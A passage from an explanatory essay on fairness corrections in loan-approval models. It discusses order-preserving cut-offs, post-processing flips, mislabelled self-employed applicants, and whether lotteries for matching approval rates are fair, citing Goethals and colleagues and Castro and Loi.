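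In-processing can therefore preserve an ordering if the developer builds it in, but some post-processing doesn't. The equalised-odds correction that uses only yes-or-no decisions turns a random quarter of the approvals in A into refusals. In the running example, about 100 people at 0.8 lose their loans while 225 people at 0.6 keep theirs. Goethals and colleagues criticise this version because the score doesn't affect whose decision it flips. With separate cut-offs on the scores, nobody at 0.8 would have lost a loan while anyone at 0.6 still had one.

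The case for preserving the order of the scores depends on whether they rank applicants correctly. Suppose 100 of B's 400 applicants at 0.2 are self-employed, and past lenders wrongly recorded many of their repaid loans as defaults. Their real chance of repaying is 70%. To raise B's approval rate to 50%, a monotone correction approves 200 applicants at 0.4 and none of the self-employed. It would have to approve everyone at 0.4 before reaching them, and even then it couldn't tell them apart from the other 300 applicants at 0.2. Here the rule that no one should lose out to a lower-rated person protects people whom the records happened to favour.

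The theorem by Goethals and colleagues allows reordering in this kind of case. Where the ranking within groups is unbiased, they recommend retraining only if it improves that ranking. If it doesn't, they recommend keeping the original ranking and setting separate cut-offs for each group where the law and the data allow it. Where the ranking is biased, they accept that a justified correction may look worse when tested against the recorded outcomes.

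A fairness penalty applied during training can reorder people, but if the training records are faulty, it won't necessarily raise the self-employed. It raises people with features typical of B, which the self-employed may not have. The lender needs separate evidence about whom the records misjudged, and it could use that evidence after training too. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) selects people for a changed decision because they show signs of individual bias, rather than because they are near the cut-off. It reports a better combination of accuracy, individual fairness and group fairness than two earlier methods on most of six tasks.

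### Is a lottery unfair?

Separate cut-offs sometimes need a lottery to match rates exactly, so two identical applicants can get different decisions. But when 300 people have the same score and the lender will approve only 100, any rule has to treat people with the same score differently. Choosing by surname or time of application would be just as arbitrary and would give some of them no chance at all.

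In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi discuss a principle from the philosopher John Broome that, in this context, requires equal chances for actual individuals. A lottery among the 300 satisfies it because each person has a one-in-three chance. Castro and Loi deny that equal error rates across groups satisfy it. Under equal opportunity, repayers in B are approved at the same rate as those in A, but a repayer in B who scores 0.2 has no chance of a loan and one who scores 0.6 is certain to get one.

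The same reasoning counts against the wider lotteries that exact equalised odds can require, in which a person just below the upper cut-off can be rejected while someone just above the lower one is accepted. If the score is informative, those applicants don't have equal claims. Allowing a small gap in error rates seems better than using the lottery, where the gap would make it unnecessary.

A correction without an explicit lottery can still depend on chance. On COMPAS, adversarial debiasing changed 16.5% of decisions in an average run, but only 1.5% of decisions changed in every run, so for most of the people affected, the result depended partly on which run the developer kept. An open lottery at least has known odds, which a lender can publish and an auditor can check. The lender should draw once for each applicant and keep the result. Otherwise someone with a one-in-three chance could apply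 three times and have a 70% chance of at least one approval.
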